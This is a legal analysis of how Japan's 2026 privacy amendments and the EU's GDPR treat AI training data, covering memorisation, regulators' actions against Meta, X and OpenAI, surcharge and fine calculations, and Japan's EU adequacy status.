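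Watanabe reports that the Japanese government said the risk of re-identification is extremely low. It reasoned that the exemption does not allow results about individuals, so the output must be more general than pseudonymised or anonymised information.

The answer doesn't really address the witness's point, because it describes what the law requires the result to be, while the witness was describing what training produces. If a model retains a patient's diagnosis, calling the model more general than anonymised data does not remove the diagnosis. The answer works better for demand forecasts and disease statistics, where a company can inspect the whole result.

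The government also relied on rules about later behaviour, including the PPC's planned safeguards against restoring the original data. Illegally restoring personal information from a model counts as improper acquisition under the APPI, and using the restored information for another purpose breaches the exemption. The government acknowledged that no general technique can prove that a model has completely erased someone's information, but it decided against prior review or compulsory outside audits. It prefers to issue guidelines and to investigate after a problem appears.

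According to Watanabe, the government said that a company that has taken the necessary processing steps and reasonable technical measures does not automatically violate the exemption or face a surcharge if some link to individuals remains. Its examples included rare combinations of characteristics, unstructured data and membership inference. This makes the condition on output less strict in practice than its wording suggests, because a developer's effort counts as well as the result.

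The upper house committee responded to the witness's concern by asking, in its resolution, for full consideration of the risk that AI models will identify particular people or infer sensitive information about them. The lower house resolution did not mention this risk. Watanabe concludes that companies should test what their models reveal as well as clean the training data.

Inference is a wider problem than memorisation, because a model can guess facts about people who were never in its training data. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2024) tested whether language models could infer details such as location, income and sex from the posts of real Reddit users. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time. Deleting a person's records from a training set would not prevent such guesses. Controlling them depends mainly on rules for how people use models, which the exemption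 only partly covers.

### Privacy-enhancing techniques

Japanese officials place much of their hope in privacy-enhancing techniques, a group of methods for analysing data while revealing less about individuals. Watanabe expects them to be central to the measures against restoration, and recommends combining them at each stage. The methods protect against different things:

| Technique | How it works | What it leaves open |
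|---|---|---|
| Removing or replacing names | The provider edits the records before sharing them | Other details may still identify someone |
| Synthetic data | The developer trains on invented records that imitate the statistics of real ones | Invented records may resemble real ones too closely |
| Federated learning | Each hospital trains the model on its own premises and shares only the updates | The finished model can still memorise |
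| Secure computation | Software calculates on encrypted data | The result can still reveal individuals |
| Differential privacy | The developer adds random noise during training | The model may become less accurate |
| Output filtering | Software blocks personal details in answers | The details stay in the model |
| Unlearning | The developer adjusts a trained model to remove the effect of some data | No general method proves that it worked |

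Differential privacy deals most directly with memorisation. Take two training sets, D and D′, that differ by one record, and a training method M that includes random noise. The method is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the result. If ε is 0.1, adding or removing a record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 10.5%, so an attacker learns very little about whether the record was there. If ε is 8, the same probability could rise almost 3,000-fold, and the guarantee on its own means little. A regulator therefore needs to know ε as well as the name of the technique. It also needs to know what counts as one record. If each web page is a record, a person who appears on fifty pages gets much weaker protection than someone who appears on one.

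### Ten million records and a hundred people

Suppose a developer trains a medical language model on the hospital records of 10 million people. Its own tests show that an attacker can extract the name and diagnosis of one person in 100,000. The calculation is simple:

10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100 people.

The model is not anonymous under the EDPB's test, even though it protects 99.999% of the patients. The test does not use an average, and the likelihood of extraction is far from insignificant for the 100 patients whose diagnoses came out. The developer therefore needs a legal basis to keep and offer the model, and an exception under Article 9 because the data concern health.

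The same figure could also describe a case where every patient faces an equal risk of one in 100,000 and nobody knows who will be affected. The expected number of affected patients is still 100, but a developer could argue that the likelihood is insignificant for each one. The EDPB has set no threshold, so a regulator could decide either way. The regulator would probably give weight to how serious a leaked diagnosis is and to the near certainty that at least one will leak.

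Under Hamburg's approach, the GDPR would not cover the stored model but would apply when the system outputs a patient's diagnosis. Under *EDPS v SRB*, a clinic that uses the model through a well-filtered interface might argue that, for the clinic, the model contains no personal data. The developer could not make that argument, because it identified the patients in its own tests.

In Japan, the result would depend largely on what the developer did before and after the tests. If the developer removed names where it could, deleted duplicate records and tested for known attacks, the government's answer suggests that the 100 cases would not automatically take the model outside the exemption. If it trained on raw files and tested only afterwards, it would have trouble arguing that its measures were reasonable. The government's answer concerns risks that remain despite precautions, and a developer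 that knows about the 100 patients but releases the model unchanged can hardly claim to have taken precautions.

It is also unclear which patients count toward the surcharge's threshold of more than 1,000 people. If only those whose diagnoses someone can extract count, the number is 100, which is too few. But if training the model never qualified as statistics creation, the hospitals had no basis under the exemption for sharing any of the records, and the number is 10 million.

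## How regulators have treated large AI developers

European regulators have influenced how large companies train AI mainly by objecting before or soon after training began, and much less through fines. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company deals mainly with the regulator in the member state where it has its main EU office. This lead authority is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) for Meta and X, and has been for OpenAI since February 2024. Other national authorities can object to the DPC's draft decisions, but a developer's legitimate-interest argument usually has to satisfy the DPC first.

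### Meta's pause and restart

In March 2024 Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it planned to train its language model on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. Users would have until 26 June to opt out, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta’s AI training model*. The DPC objected to parts of the plan, and the privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries. Meta paused the project in June.

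The DPC then asked the EDPB for the opinion on AI models that the board issued that December. Meta revised its plan in response, other national authorities commented on it, and the DPC recommended further changes. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists what Meta did:

- notified all users in both 2024 and 2025, and gave them more time to respond
- simplified the objection form, made it work inside the apps and kept it available for more than a year
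- told users how to make all their old public posts private
- added measures to remove identifying details, filter the training data and filter the model's output
- updated its written assessments, including the one on legitimate interest

Meta began training its AI on 27 May 2025. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) neither prohibited the training nor formally approved it, but required Meta to report by October 2025 on how well its safeguards worked.

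Most of these changes concerned notice and the chance to object. Apart from filtering, they did not narrow the material Meta could use, which was still public content from adults. In-app notices also could not reach people without an account who appear in other users' posts.

The deadline mattered because a late objection achieves less. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) warned users that objecting would protect their data only from future training, since nobody can yet undo past training. (This fits awkwardly with the same office's view that language models store no personal data, although a post can influence a model without being stored in it.)

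### The Cologne court's reasoning

The Cologne case over sensitive data also concerned Meta's legitimate-interest argument. The consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW sent Meta a warning on 30 April 2025 and applied for an injunction on 12 May. It argued that Meta had not shown the training to be necessary and proportionate, according to the judgment of the Cologne Higher Regional Court (OLG Köln). The court refused the injunction on 23 May, four days before Meta's start date for the training.

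According to a summary in the German law journal Betriebs-Berater (2025), the court accepted AI training as a legitimate purpose. It saw no milder means that would work equally well, since training needs large amounts of data that nobody can reliably and completely anonymise. In weighing Meta's interests against those of users, it relied on Meta's plan to use only public posts, which search engines could also find. Meta had announced the plan in 2024, and users could object or make their posts private. Meta would also leave direct identifiers, such as names and email addresses, out of the training data.

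The changes Meta made after talks with regulators helped it in court. Its original 2024 plan gave users only a few weeks to object, which would have made the balance between Meta's interests and users' rights harder to defend.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) sees important guidance in the judgment for any company that wants to train AI on user or customer data. The court's method does offer that guidance, but the result depended heavily on the posts being public, so a bank that wanted to train a model on its customers' messages could not use the argument about search engines. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called the decision "unbelievable", according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*.

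### noyb's case against the opt-out

noyb argues that Meta should have asked for consent. Its chairman, Max Schrems, pointed out that the EU Court of Justice had already rejected legitimate interest as a basis for Meta's targeted advertising, as quoted in The Star's *Advocacy group threatens Meta with injunction over use of EU data* (2025). If Meta cannot use people's data to choose which advertisements they see, Schrems reasoned, it can hardly use all of their data to train AI.

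AI training resembles targeted advertising in that users who posted holiday photos in 2012 did not expect their data to be used for either. But targeted advertising requires a profile of each user, while training mainly extracts general patterns. The EDPB knew of the advertising judgment and still accepted in 2024 that legitimate interest could be a legal basis for AI training.

noyb's argument about necessity is stronger. noyb notes that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had no access to Meta's social media data and yet, in its view, built better models. Schrems also suggested that consent from 10% of Meta's roughly 400 million European users would be enough to learn European languages and idioms, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta served with 'cease and desist' notice for using Europeans' data*. That would still be 40 million people.

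Meta could reply that users who consent might differ from those who don't, for instance in age or dialect, and that its competitors also train on scraped data without consent. The necessity condition therefore depends on whether a model trained on 40 million users' posts would be noticeably worse than one trained on ten times as many, and nobody seems to have tested this publicly. A regulator could have asked Meta to compare the two using a small model before allowing the larger collection.

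noyb has not persuaded the Irish regulator. noyb's case record shows that the DPC decided one of the 2024 complaints on 16 March 2026, and noyb lists that case as lost.

### X and Grok

In May 2024, X (formerly Twitter) began using European users' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot of its sister company xAI, without waiting for the view of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). It added an opt-out setting only in July. In August the DPC asked Ireland's High Court for an urgent order against X, the first time it had used this power.

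The judge did not have to rule on legitimate interest, because X agreed within days to stop using the data it had taken from European users' public posts between 7 May and 1 August 2024. In September X made this undertaking permanent and the DPC ended the proceedings. The undertaking covered only that data and did not settle whether X could train on later posts.

In April 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) opened an inquiry into whether X had lawfully and transparently used public posts to train Grok. The inquiry had led to no fine by March 2026, when the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counted only one fine in Europe, Italy's against OpenAI. That count omits Italy's 5 million euro fine in 2025 against the company behind the companion chatbot Replika. The DPC opened another inquiry in February 2026, but it concerns sexualised images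 of real people that Grok generated, not how Grok was trained.

Meta consulted Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) before training on user data and lost about a year. X started training before consulting the DPC and had to give up three months of data. If the DPC's inquiry into X ends without a serious penalty, other developers may reasonably conclude that X lost less than Meta did.

### Italy's block and fine against OpenAI

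Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against OpenAI before the company had a lead authority in the EU. On 20 March 2023 a software error showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations, and may also have exposed names, email addresses and partial card details. Ten days later the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, citing both the leak and the lack of a legal basis for training, and OpenAI suspended ChatGPT there.

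On 11 April the Garante lifted the order on nine conditions. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the later decision that imposed the fine, lists them. OpenAI had to publish a notice about training and let people object, including those who had never used ChatGPT. It had to correct false personal details in the chatbot's answers or, if that was technically impossible, delete the data. It also had to change its legal basis for training from its contract with users to either consent or legitimate interest. The remaining conditions included age checks and a public information campaign.

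OpenAI chose legitimate interest as its legal basis, and the service returned to Italy within weeks. The block led to an objection form and a public notice much faster than the fine proceedings could have.

The Garante announced the 15 million euro fine on 20 December 2024. It was about 1.58% of OpenAI's 2023 turnover, and had three parts:

| Violation | Fine |
|---|---|
| No proof of a legal basis identified before training, poor transparency and no age checks | 9,000,000 euros |
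| Failure to report the March 2023 leak to the Garante | 320,000 euros |
| Failure to run the information campaign as ordered | 5,680,000 euros |

The Garante faulted OpenAI because it could not show that it had identified any legal basis before it started training. It did not rule out legitimate interest as a basis. It also considered that people who did not use ChatGPT had practically no expectation that OpenAI would train on their data, and that the training might affect the entire Italian population. OpenAI replied that it was a small research organisation that had not foreseen ChatGPT's success. The Garante rejected this argument because a company must comply with the GDPR before it processes personal data, however popular its product later becomes.

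### Why the Rome court annulled the fine

On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision, including the fine and the six-month information campaign the Garante had ordered. The court examined only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, that the Garante had no competence to decide the case.

OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had opened formal sanction proceedings three weeks earlier. The court found that the Garante was entitled to open them but should have handed the case to the DPC as soon as Ireland became the lead authority. The court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which pending cases move to a new lead authority unless the first regulator has already made a final decision.

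The Garante argued that this rule applied only to ongoing violations. It had sent those parts of the case to Ireland and kept those it considered complete. But the EDPB had written that its opinion "mainly" concerned continuing violations, and the court inferred from that word that the opinion could also cover completed ones. The court added that nobody should have to decide how long a violation lasted before knowing which regulator is competent.

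*Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, finds the court's reasoning unpersuasive and warns of an enforcement gap when a company launches its product. A developer could release a model across Europe without an EU office, then choose its regulator by opening an office after an investigation begins. Under the court's rule, the DPC can still pursue the violations, but it would be starting on conduct from 2022 and 2023 that another authority has already investigated, and it has many other large companies to supervise.

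However, the Garante's approach split one company's conduct between two authorities, which the one-stop-shop is meant to prevent. Other national regulators with open cases against OpenAI sent their files to Ireland. It might be better to let the first regulator finish a case once it has formally stated its charges, but the EDPB would have to change its opinion to allow this.

The judgment does not settle whether OpenAI trained its models lawfully. The Garante could still appeal when the court ruled, and it describes its own decision as "temporarily removed" from its website.

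### Japan's warning to OpenAI

The PPC treated OpenAI more leniently. On 2 June 2023 it published a warning (注意喚起) to the company under Article 147 of the APPI, which lets the regulator give guidance and advice. ChatGPT stayed available in Japan, and the PPC had no power to impose a fine.

The warning reminded OpenAI not to acquire sensitive data without consent unless an exception applied. According to Watanabe, the PPC asked the company to take these steps when collecting training data:

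1. Try to keep sensitive data out of the collection.
2. Reduce any that remain as soon as possible after collection.
3. If some are still found, delete them or make the people unidentifiable before turning the material into a training set.
4. Stop collecting from particular sites when individuals or the PPC ask, unless there is a good reason to refuse.

OpenAI was also told not to use sensitive data from the chats of users who had opted out of training without a good reason, and to explain its purposes in Japanese. These requests overlap considerably with the conditions the Garante had set two months earlier. The fourth request resembles the GDPR's right to object.

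Watanabe considers the new statistics exemption consistent with the warning, because the government expects companies to remove or disguise sensitive data before training. But the PPC based its warning on the consent rule for sensitive data, which the exemption removes for public data used to create statistics. Once the exemption applies, the PPC will have to rely on the requirement that the data be necessary and on its own rules about safeguards. It could keep the 2023 standard by writing the four steps into its guidelines.

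The warning is still the PPC's best-known action against a model developer. In February 2025 the PPC also alerted the public that the Chinese company DeepSeek stores users' data in China, but this was advice to users rather than a measure about training.

### Fines and the surcharge

Under the current APPI, the PPC usually issues a recommendation first and an order only if the company ignores it. The 2026 Act will let the PPC issue orders sooner and require companies to inform the people affected, according to Baker McKenzie's summary of the bill. The surcharge adds a financial penalty, but it works very differently from a GDPR fine.

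| | GDPR fine | Japan's surcharge |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Up to 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower maximum for some violations | Equal to what the company received for the violation |
| People affected | No minimum | More than 1,000 |
| Fault | Intent or negligence | Lack of due care to prevent the violation |
| Minor harm | Usually lowers the fine | No surcharge |
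| Poor data security | Covered | Not covered |
| Repeated violations | Can raise the fine | Raise the surcharge |
| Reporting oneself | Can lower the fine | Lowers the surcharge |

The surcharge applies to four kinds of violation:

- giving personal information to someone likely to use it for illegal acts or unfair discrimination
- obtaining personal information by deception or other improper means
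- sharing personal data without the required consent
- breaking the rules of the statistics exemption, for example by selling data received under it

Opposition members of the Diet called the surcharge too low and too narrow. The Communist Party objected most strongly to leaving out security failures, since these cause many of the worst leaks. Critics also noted that it does not cover ordinary use beyond the stated purpose or the unlawful acquisition of sensitive data. A developer that scraped sensitive data without consent and without meeting the exemption's conditions might therefore escape the surcharge, even though collecting sensitive data without consent was the PPC's main concern about OpenAI in 2023.

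The government defended the surcharge as a "small start". It also argued that security failures range from deliberate neglect to simple mistakes, and that the money a company saves by neglecting security is hard to calculate. That calculation matters because the surcharge is based on the company's gain. A European regulator does not need to know what a company saved, because it can set the fine according to turnover and the seriousness of the violation.

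The same difficulty could arise with AI training. A developer that misuses hospital records to improve its own model may receive no separate payment for it, unlike someone who sells a database for a definite price. The PPC would have to decide how much of the model's revenue, if any, came from the misuse. Watanabe expects disputes about how to identify and estimate such gains. The upper house committee asked the government to review the surcharge amounts and the conditions that limit the surcharge, while the lower house committee was also concerned that the surcharge might intimidate businesses.

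GDPR fines are less formidable in practice than their maximum suggests. PPC Land, a marketing news site, cites EDPB data showing that only 1.3% of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 led to a fine. It also quotes noyb's claim that Ireland has collected 0.6% of the fines it has imposed on large technology companies. Much of the rest was under appeal, so the low figure reflects delay more than what companies will eventually pay.

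### Selling data on 2 million people

Suppose a company with worldwide turnover of 10 billion euros receives data on 2 million people under the statistics exemption to train a model. It then sells the data to a marketing firm for 300 million yen, which the exemption forbids.

In Japan, the sale affects more than 1,000 people. If the company took no due care and the harm is not minor, the surcharge equals what it received:

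300 million yen ÷ 2 million people = 150 yen per person.

At an assumed rate of 180 yen to the euro, 300 million yen is about 1.67 million euros, or less than 0.02% of the company's turnover.

If the company made a comparable unlawful sale of European data, the maximum fine under the GDPR would be

4% × 10 billion euros = 400 million euros,

which is 240 times the surcharge. A regulator would rarely impose the maximum. At 1.58% of turnover, the rate in the OpenAI case, the fine would be 158 million euros, still about 95 times the surcharge.

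A surcharge equal to the gain also deters poorly if companies often escape detection. If the PPC discovers one such sale in five, the company's average result per sale is

300 million − (1/5 × 300 million) = 240 million yen.

The company still expects a profit because the surcharge takes back the price only if the PPC finds out. The surcharge would have to be five times the gain to remove that expected profit. This calculation leaves out the company's costs, reputational damage, the higher surcharge for repeat offenders and possible criminal penalties. Those could well deter a well-known company, but a little-known data broker has less to lose.

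The company in the example would owe no surcharge if the data concerned only 900 people, or if it had left the records unprotected and criminals had stolen them as a result. It could also avoid the surcharge by showing that it had taken due care, for instance if an employee had bypassed proper controls to make the sale.

### Companies without assets in Japan

The PPC can send a surcharge order abroad through Japanese consulates and enforce it against the company's assets in Japan. The government admitted in the Diet that collection is difficult if the company has no assets there. Large AI developers with Japanese offices and paying customers have assets to seize, so this difficulty mainly concerns smaller developers and data brokers.

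The PPC will gain the power to ask cloud providers and other intermediaries to take steps to stop violations that they make possible. This may help if a foreign broker sells Japanese medical records from a rented server, because the company that owns the server may be easier to reach than the broker.

A higher maximum fine does not ensure that foreign companies comply. Clearview AI, an American company that scraped billions of photographs of faces, has largely ignored fines from several European regulators. But the GDPR generally requires a company outside the EU to appoint a representative there if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour, so regulators at least have someone to contact.

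The Japanese government is also preparing stronger powers under its separate AI law, which now allows little more than investigation and guidance. Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reports that a government panel outlined a bill with penalties on 27 November 2026. The bill would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks. It would not extend the surcharge to the data protection violations that the Diet left out.

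### Group lawsuits

In the EU, organisations can go to court without waiting for a regulator, as Verbraucherzentrale NRW did in Cologne. noyb has standing under the EU's Collective Redress Directive, so it can seek injunctions and bring collective claims. Schrems suggested that Meta's 400 million European users might each claim about 500 euros over AI training, or 200 billion euros in total.

That total is far higher than any likely award. The Court of Justice has held that a GDPR violation entitles people to compensation only if they have suffered damage. In a 2024 case about data scraped from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about 100 euros could be appropriate for a mere loss of control over one's data. Still, if just 1% of Meta's users won that amount, Meta would owe 400 million euros.

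Japan has no comparable route for data protection claims, because the government is still working out how the postponed scheme for consumer organisations would fit with existing consumer law. Both Diet committees asked the government to continue this work. For now, a patient who believes a developer has misused hospital records can complain to the PPC or sue individually, but a lawsuit would often cost more than the patient could hope to recover.

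## Adequacy: whether Japan's protection remains essentially equivalent

The PPC's limited powers also matter to people in Europe, because companies can send Europeans' personal data to Japan without a special contract or permission. The European Commission allowed this in an adequacy decision of 23 January 2019. The APPI had no statistics exemption then, so the Commission will have to check whether Japanese law still protects European data well enough.

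### How the EU grants and withdraws adequacy

Article 45 of the GDPR lets the Commission declare that a place outside the EU protects personal data adequately. The declaration can cover a whole country, a territory or a single sector, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining data adequacy*. The Commission looks at the country's data protection law, the rights people can enforce there, the independence of the regulator, the rules on onward transfer and the government's access to data. The EDPB then gives a non-binding opinion, and a committee of member state representatives votes.

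The GDPR does not define "adequate", so its meaning comes from *Schrems I*, a Court of Justice judgment of October 2015. The case began with Max Schrems's complaint about Facebook's transfers of data to the United States. The court held that a country's protection must be essentially equivalent to the EU's, though the country may use different means if they work in practice. It struck down the Commission's decision approving Safe Harbour, a scheme in which American companies certified their own compliance.

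After adopting a decision, the Commission must keep monitoring the country and review the decision at least every four years. If protection is no longer adequate, the Commission must amend, suspend or repeal the decision as far as necessary, so it can exclude one kind of data and leave the rest of the decision in force. These changes do not apply retroactively. The Commission must also consult the country about a remedy.

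The Court of Justice can also strike down an adequacy decision without the Commission's agreement. Anyone may complain to a national data protection authority. The authority cannot set the decision aside, but it can take the matter to a national court, which can refer it to the Court of Justice. Under *Schrems I*, the judges must also consider what has happened since the Commission adopted the decision, so a challenger could cite Japan's 2026 Act against the 2019 decision.

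The Court of Justice has struck down two adequacy decisions, in 2015 and 2020. Both concerned the United States, and the main problem was the American government's access to data. The court has not yet had to decide whether an exemption for companies, like Japan's, can make a country's protection inadequate.

### The 2019 decision and the Supplementary Rules

The decision on Japan covers transfers to businesses, which under the APPI include non-profit organisations. It does not cover transfers to public bodies, or to universities, the press, religious groups and political groups for their academic, journalistic, religious or political work. A Japanese AI company can receive European data under the decision, but a university laboratory cannot receive it for research. Japan adopted a matching decision for data going to the EU.

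The Commission did not find the APPI adequate by itself. To close the main gaps, the PPC adopted the Supplementary Rules on 15 June 2018, and it revised them in 2023:

| Subject | What the rule requires for data from the EU | Since April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data | Companies must also treat data on sex life, sexual orientation and trade union membership as sensitive | Rule 1 |
| Data kept for a short time | People have rights over their data even if the company plans to delete them within six months | Part of the APPI, for everyone's data |
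| Purpose | A company must record the purpose for which it received the data and stay within it | Rule 2 |
| Onward transfer | A company needs informed consent, a destination that the PPC recognises as equivalent, or a binding arrangement with the recipient | Rule 3, with the duty to inform now also in the APPI |
| Pseudonymised data | Companies may use them only for statistics | Rule 4, new in 2023 |
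| Anonymised data | Data count as anonymised only if the company has destroyed the information that would allow anyone to reverse the process | Rule 5 |

The PPC can enforce the rules, and Europeans can rely on them in Japanese courts, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2023), the detailed report on the first review.

In its opinion of December 2018, the EDPB wrote that it did not expect Japan to copy European law, but it had several reservations. It doubted that Japanese companies could track European data from arrival to deletion, which they would have to do to apply stricter rules to that data. It noted that the APPI gave people no right to withdraw consent. It worried that Europeans would struggle to complain, because the PPC's helpline operated only in Japanese. The Commission adopted the adequacy decision the following month.

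### The first review

Japan amended the APPI in 2020 and again in 2021, so the first review largely covered new law. The European Commission's *First review of the functioning of the adequacy decision for Japan* (3 April 2023) concluded that Japan still provided adequate protection and that the two systems had moved closer together. Japanese companies now had to report serious data breaches, for example, and people had more grounds to make a company stop using their data.

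Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, says that the arrangement was "renewed" in 2023. The EU confirmed its decision on Japan rather than renewing it, because the decision has no expiry date and stays in force unless the Commission or the Court of Justice ends it.

The review was less favourable on enforcement. Between April 2019 and September 2020, the PPC gave companies guidance in 210 cases but issued only five recommendations and two binding orders. No company was fined for defying an order. The PPC had received no complaints about the Supplementary Rules and opened no investigations into them. The Commission's staff suggested that a general Japanese preference for guidance over coercion might explain the figures, but still encouraged the PPC to use its binding powers more.

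The PPC had asked businesses and their associations how they followed the Supplementary Rules. Some kept European data separate, while others applied the stricter rules to all their data. These answers are some evidence of compliance, though they are self-reported. The lack of complaints is weak evidence, because European customers are unlikely to learn that a Japanese company has used their data beyond its recorded purpose. On its website, the PPC still described the inquiry line as "Japanese only" more than two years after the EDPB had raised the problem.

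The Commission recommended random checks on compliance with the Supplementary Rules, clearer guidance on onward transfers, and a statement on the website that help in English was available in principle. The PPC had said it was considering random checks.

The 2023 report proposed reviewing the decision every four years instead of every two, but gave no date for the next review. A reasonable estimate is April 2027, four years after the report was published. If the four years run from the review meeting in October 2021, the next review is already late. The first review was also late, since two years from the decision would have been January 2021. By April 2027, the PPC may have finished its rules on the statistics exemption, but companies may not yet be able to use it.

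### The precedent of pseudonymised data

The Commission has already dealt with one case in which Japan loosened its rules for data analysis. The 2020 amendment created a category called pseudonymised personal information, for records from which a company has removed names and other identifiers. A company can use such records without consent for a new purpose, even one unrelated to the original, and does not have to report leaks of them or answer requests for access, correction or deletion.

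In return, the company may not try to identify the people in the records or use the records to contact them. With limited exceptions, it also may not share the records. The PPC told the Commission that these restrictions reflected the legislature's intention to limit the category essentially to statistics, although the Act did not expressly limit it that way.

The Commission did not accept the explanation alone, and after further talks the PPC wrote the limit into Supplementary Rule 4. A company may use pseudonymised data from the EU only for statistical surveys or to produce statistical results. The result must be aggregate data, and nobody may use it to support measures or decisions about a particular person. This wording closely follows Recital 162 of the GDPR. The rule also always treats pseudonymised data from the EU as personal information in Japan, even when the company holding them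 cannot identify anyone.

With this rule in place, the Commission's staff concluded that the protection was essentially equivalent to what the GDPR requires for statistics. They promised to look at the category again in the next review.

The Supplementary Rules did confine the relaxation to statistics, but only from 1 April 2023, when Rule 4 took effect. The amendment had taken effect on 1 April 2022, so for a year companies could use the new category for European data without any express limit to statistics.

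The precedent shows that the Commission will accept a Japanese relaxation if the PPC adds a rule for European data. It is less reassuring about the substance of the 2026 Act, because the Commission relied on restrictions that the statistics exemption does not contain:

| | Pseudonymised data from the EU | Data shared under the statistics exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Names | The company must remove them | They may stay if necessary |
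| Sharing with another company | Forbidden, with limited exceptions | Allowed once, with a public notice and an agreement |
| Result | Aggregate data | Information about trends, which can include an AI model |
| Using the result for decisions about a particular person | Forbidden | Not expressly forbidden |

If the PPC copied the wording of Rule 4 into a new rule on the exemption, companies could still use European data for a report on hotel demand. They probably could not use the data to train a model that helps doctors diagnose patients, because doctors would use the results to make decisions about particular people.

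### The argument that Japan no longer qualifies

A challenger who wanted to end or limit the decision would have to establish four points:

1. A country's protection is adequate only if it is essentially equivalent to the EU's.
2. The statistics exemption applies to data received from the EU.
3. It reduces the protection of those data below essential equivalence.
4. No other rule makes up for the reduction.

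Essential equivalence is a settled legal requirement, but what has to be equivalent is open to argument. The Commission assesses a system as a whole and has never required the same list of legal grounds. It found Japan adequate even though the APPI has no general counterpart to Article 6 of the GDPR, so the lack of a legitimate-interest test cannot be decisive by itself.

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also leaves room for Japan's approach. Article 8 requires companies to process data fairly, for specified purposes, and with consent or "some other legitimate basis laid down by law". A legislature can provide that basis for a whole class of uses, as EU countries do for official statistics. The law must still be proportionate, so a challenge to the exemption's breadth would be stronger than a challenge to the Diet's weighing of the competing interests in advance.

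### Whether the exemption reaches European data

The exemption covers personal data wherever they came from, so a company could try to use it for European records. Supplementary Rule 2 may prevent this. Suppose a French hotel group sends guest records to a Tokyo company that handles its bookings. The Tokyo company must record handling bookings as the purpose and use the records only for that. Giving them to a developer to train a demand model would be a different purpose.

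It is unclear whether Article 30-2(5) prevails over the Supplementary Rules. Rijo explains in an account of the draft rules that Article 30-2(5) permits sharing despite the purpose limit in Article 18 and the consent rule in Article 27(1). The Supplementary Rules build on these articles. The Tokyo company could argue that a rule adding detail to Article 18 has no effect where the Diet has lifted Article 18, and that a statute outranks a regulator's rules anyway. The French group could reply that the Supplementary Rules exist to hold European data to a stricter standard than the statute does.

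The French group's reading fits the purpose of the rules better, but the Tokyo company's reading has support in the wording of the Act. Until the PPC clarifies the point, the Commission cannot safely assume that European data are outside the exemption.

The provision on public sensitive data raises this problem less often. A Japanese developer that scrapes a Spanish blog collects the data itself instead of receiving them from a company in the EU, so it does not depend on the adequacy decision. The GDPR may apply to the developer directly in some cases.

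### Whether protection falls too far

If the exemption does apply to the hotel records, the Tokyo company could share them without the guests' consent. The guests would have no general right to refuse, whereas they could object to a developer in France that relied on legitimate interest. They would probably never see the notice on a Japanese website.

Japan's main reply is the output limit and the restrictions on using the records for anything else or passing them on. This is a good answer for a table of hotel stays by month and region. The guests lose some control over their data, but the table cannot affect them personally and, if the PPC keeps the deletion safeguard, the developer has to delete the records when it no longer needs them.

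The reply is weaker for a model that memorises training data. The Commission has twice insisted that data which are personal under the GDPR must keep their protection in Japan, for anonymised data in 2018 and for pseudonymised data in 2023. The same problem arises if Japan treats a model as non-personal but the EDPB would find personal data in it, and neither existing rule clearly covers that case.

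Japan can also point to the GDPR's own favourable treatment of statistics, which includes a presumption that statistical reuse is compatible with the original purpose. An EU member state could probably pass Japan's exemption as a national law on statistics for aggregate results, if it added safeguards. But Article 89 of the GDPR requires companies to use data that do not identify people whenever that is enough for the purpose, while Japan's Act requires only that the data be necessary. A member state would also struggle to bring a general-purpose chatbot within the GDPR's idea of statistics.

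Health data are the most difficult case. Article 9 of the GDPR allows their use for statistics under a law that is proportionate and contains suitable, specific safeguards. The Diet's law leaves most of the specific safeguards to the PPC and contains no general duty to remove names. Supplementary Rule 1 extends the APPI's consent requirement to European data on sexual orientation, for example, and the exemption weakens that rule by removing the need for consent.

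Japanese law gives people more power to object than the phrase "no right to refuse" suggests. Under Article 35 of the APPI, people can ask a company to stop using their data if the use is likely to harm their rights or interests. The company must in principle comply unless another interest outweighs theirs. In the 2023 review, the Commission's staff called this a right to object and welcomed its expansion. Judging by the PPC secretariat's October paper, the right appears to survive under the exemption. It is narrower than the right in Article 21 of the GDPR because the person has to show likely harm, which is hard when nobody has yet misused the training data.

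The exemption changes another safeguard from the 2023 review. When a Japanese company sends data abroad under a binding arrangement, it must tell people who ask how the recipient protects their data, how often the company checks and whether foreign laws interfere with that protection. Watanabe notes that Article 28(3), which imposes this duty, will not apply to sharing abroad under the exemption. The company must instead publish information and ensure continuing protection. More people could learn about the transfer this way, but the value of publication will depend on how much detail the PPC requires.

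Protection also has to work in practice, and the 2026 Act makes it easier for the PPC to issue orders. In *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026), an interview published by BUSINESS LAWYERS, the administrative law scholar Katsuya Uga says that the old conditions for orders were too strict. In 20 years the PPC had issued only one emergency order, which does not require a prior recommendation. Even an ordinary order required serious harm to be imminent, whereas the new Act requires only a risk of serious harm. Uga would also have dropped the usual requirement of a prior recommendation. The European Commission can count the stronger powers in Japan's favour, though it will want to see the PPC use them.

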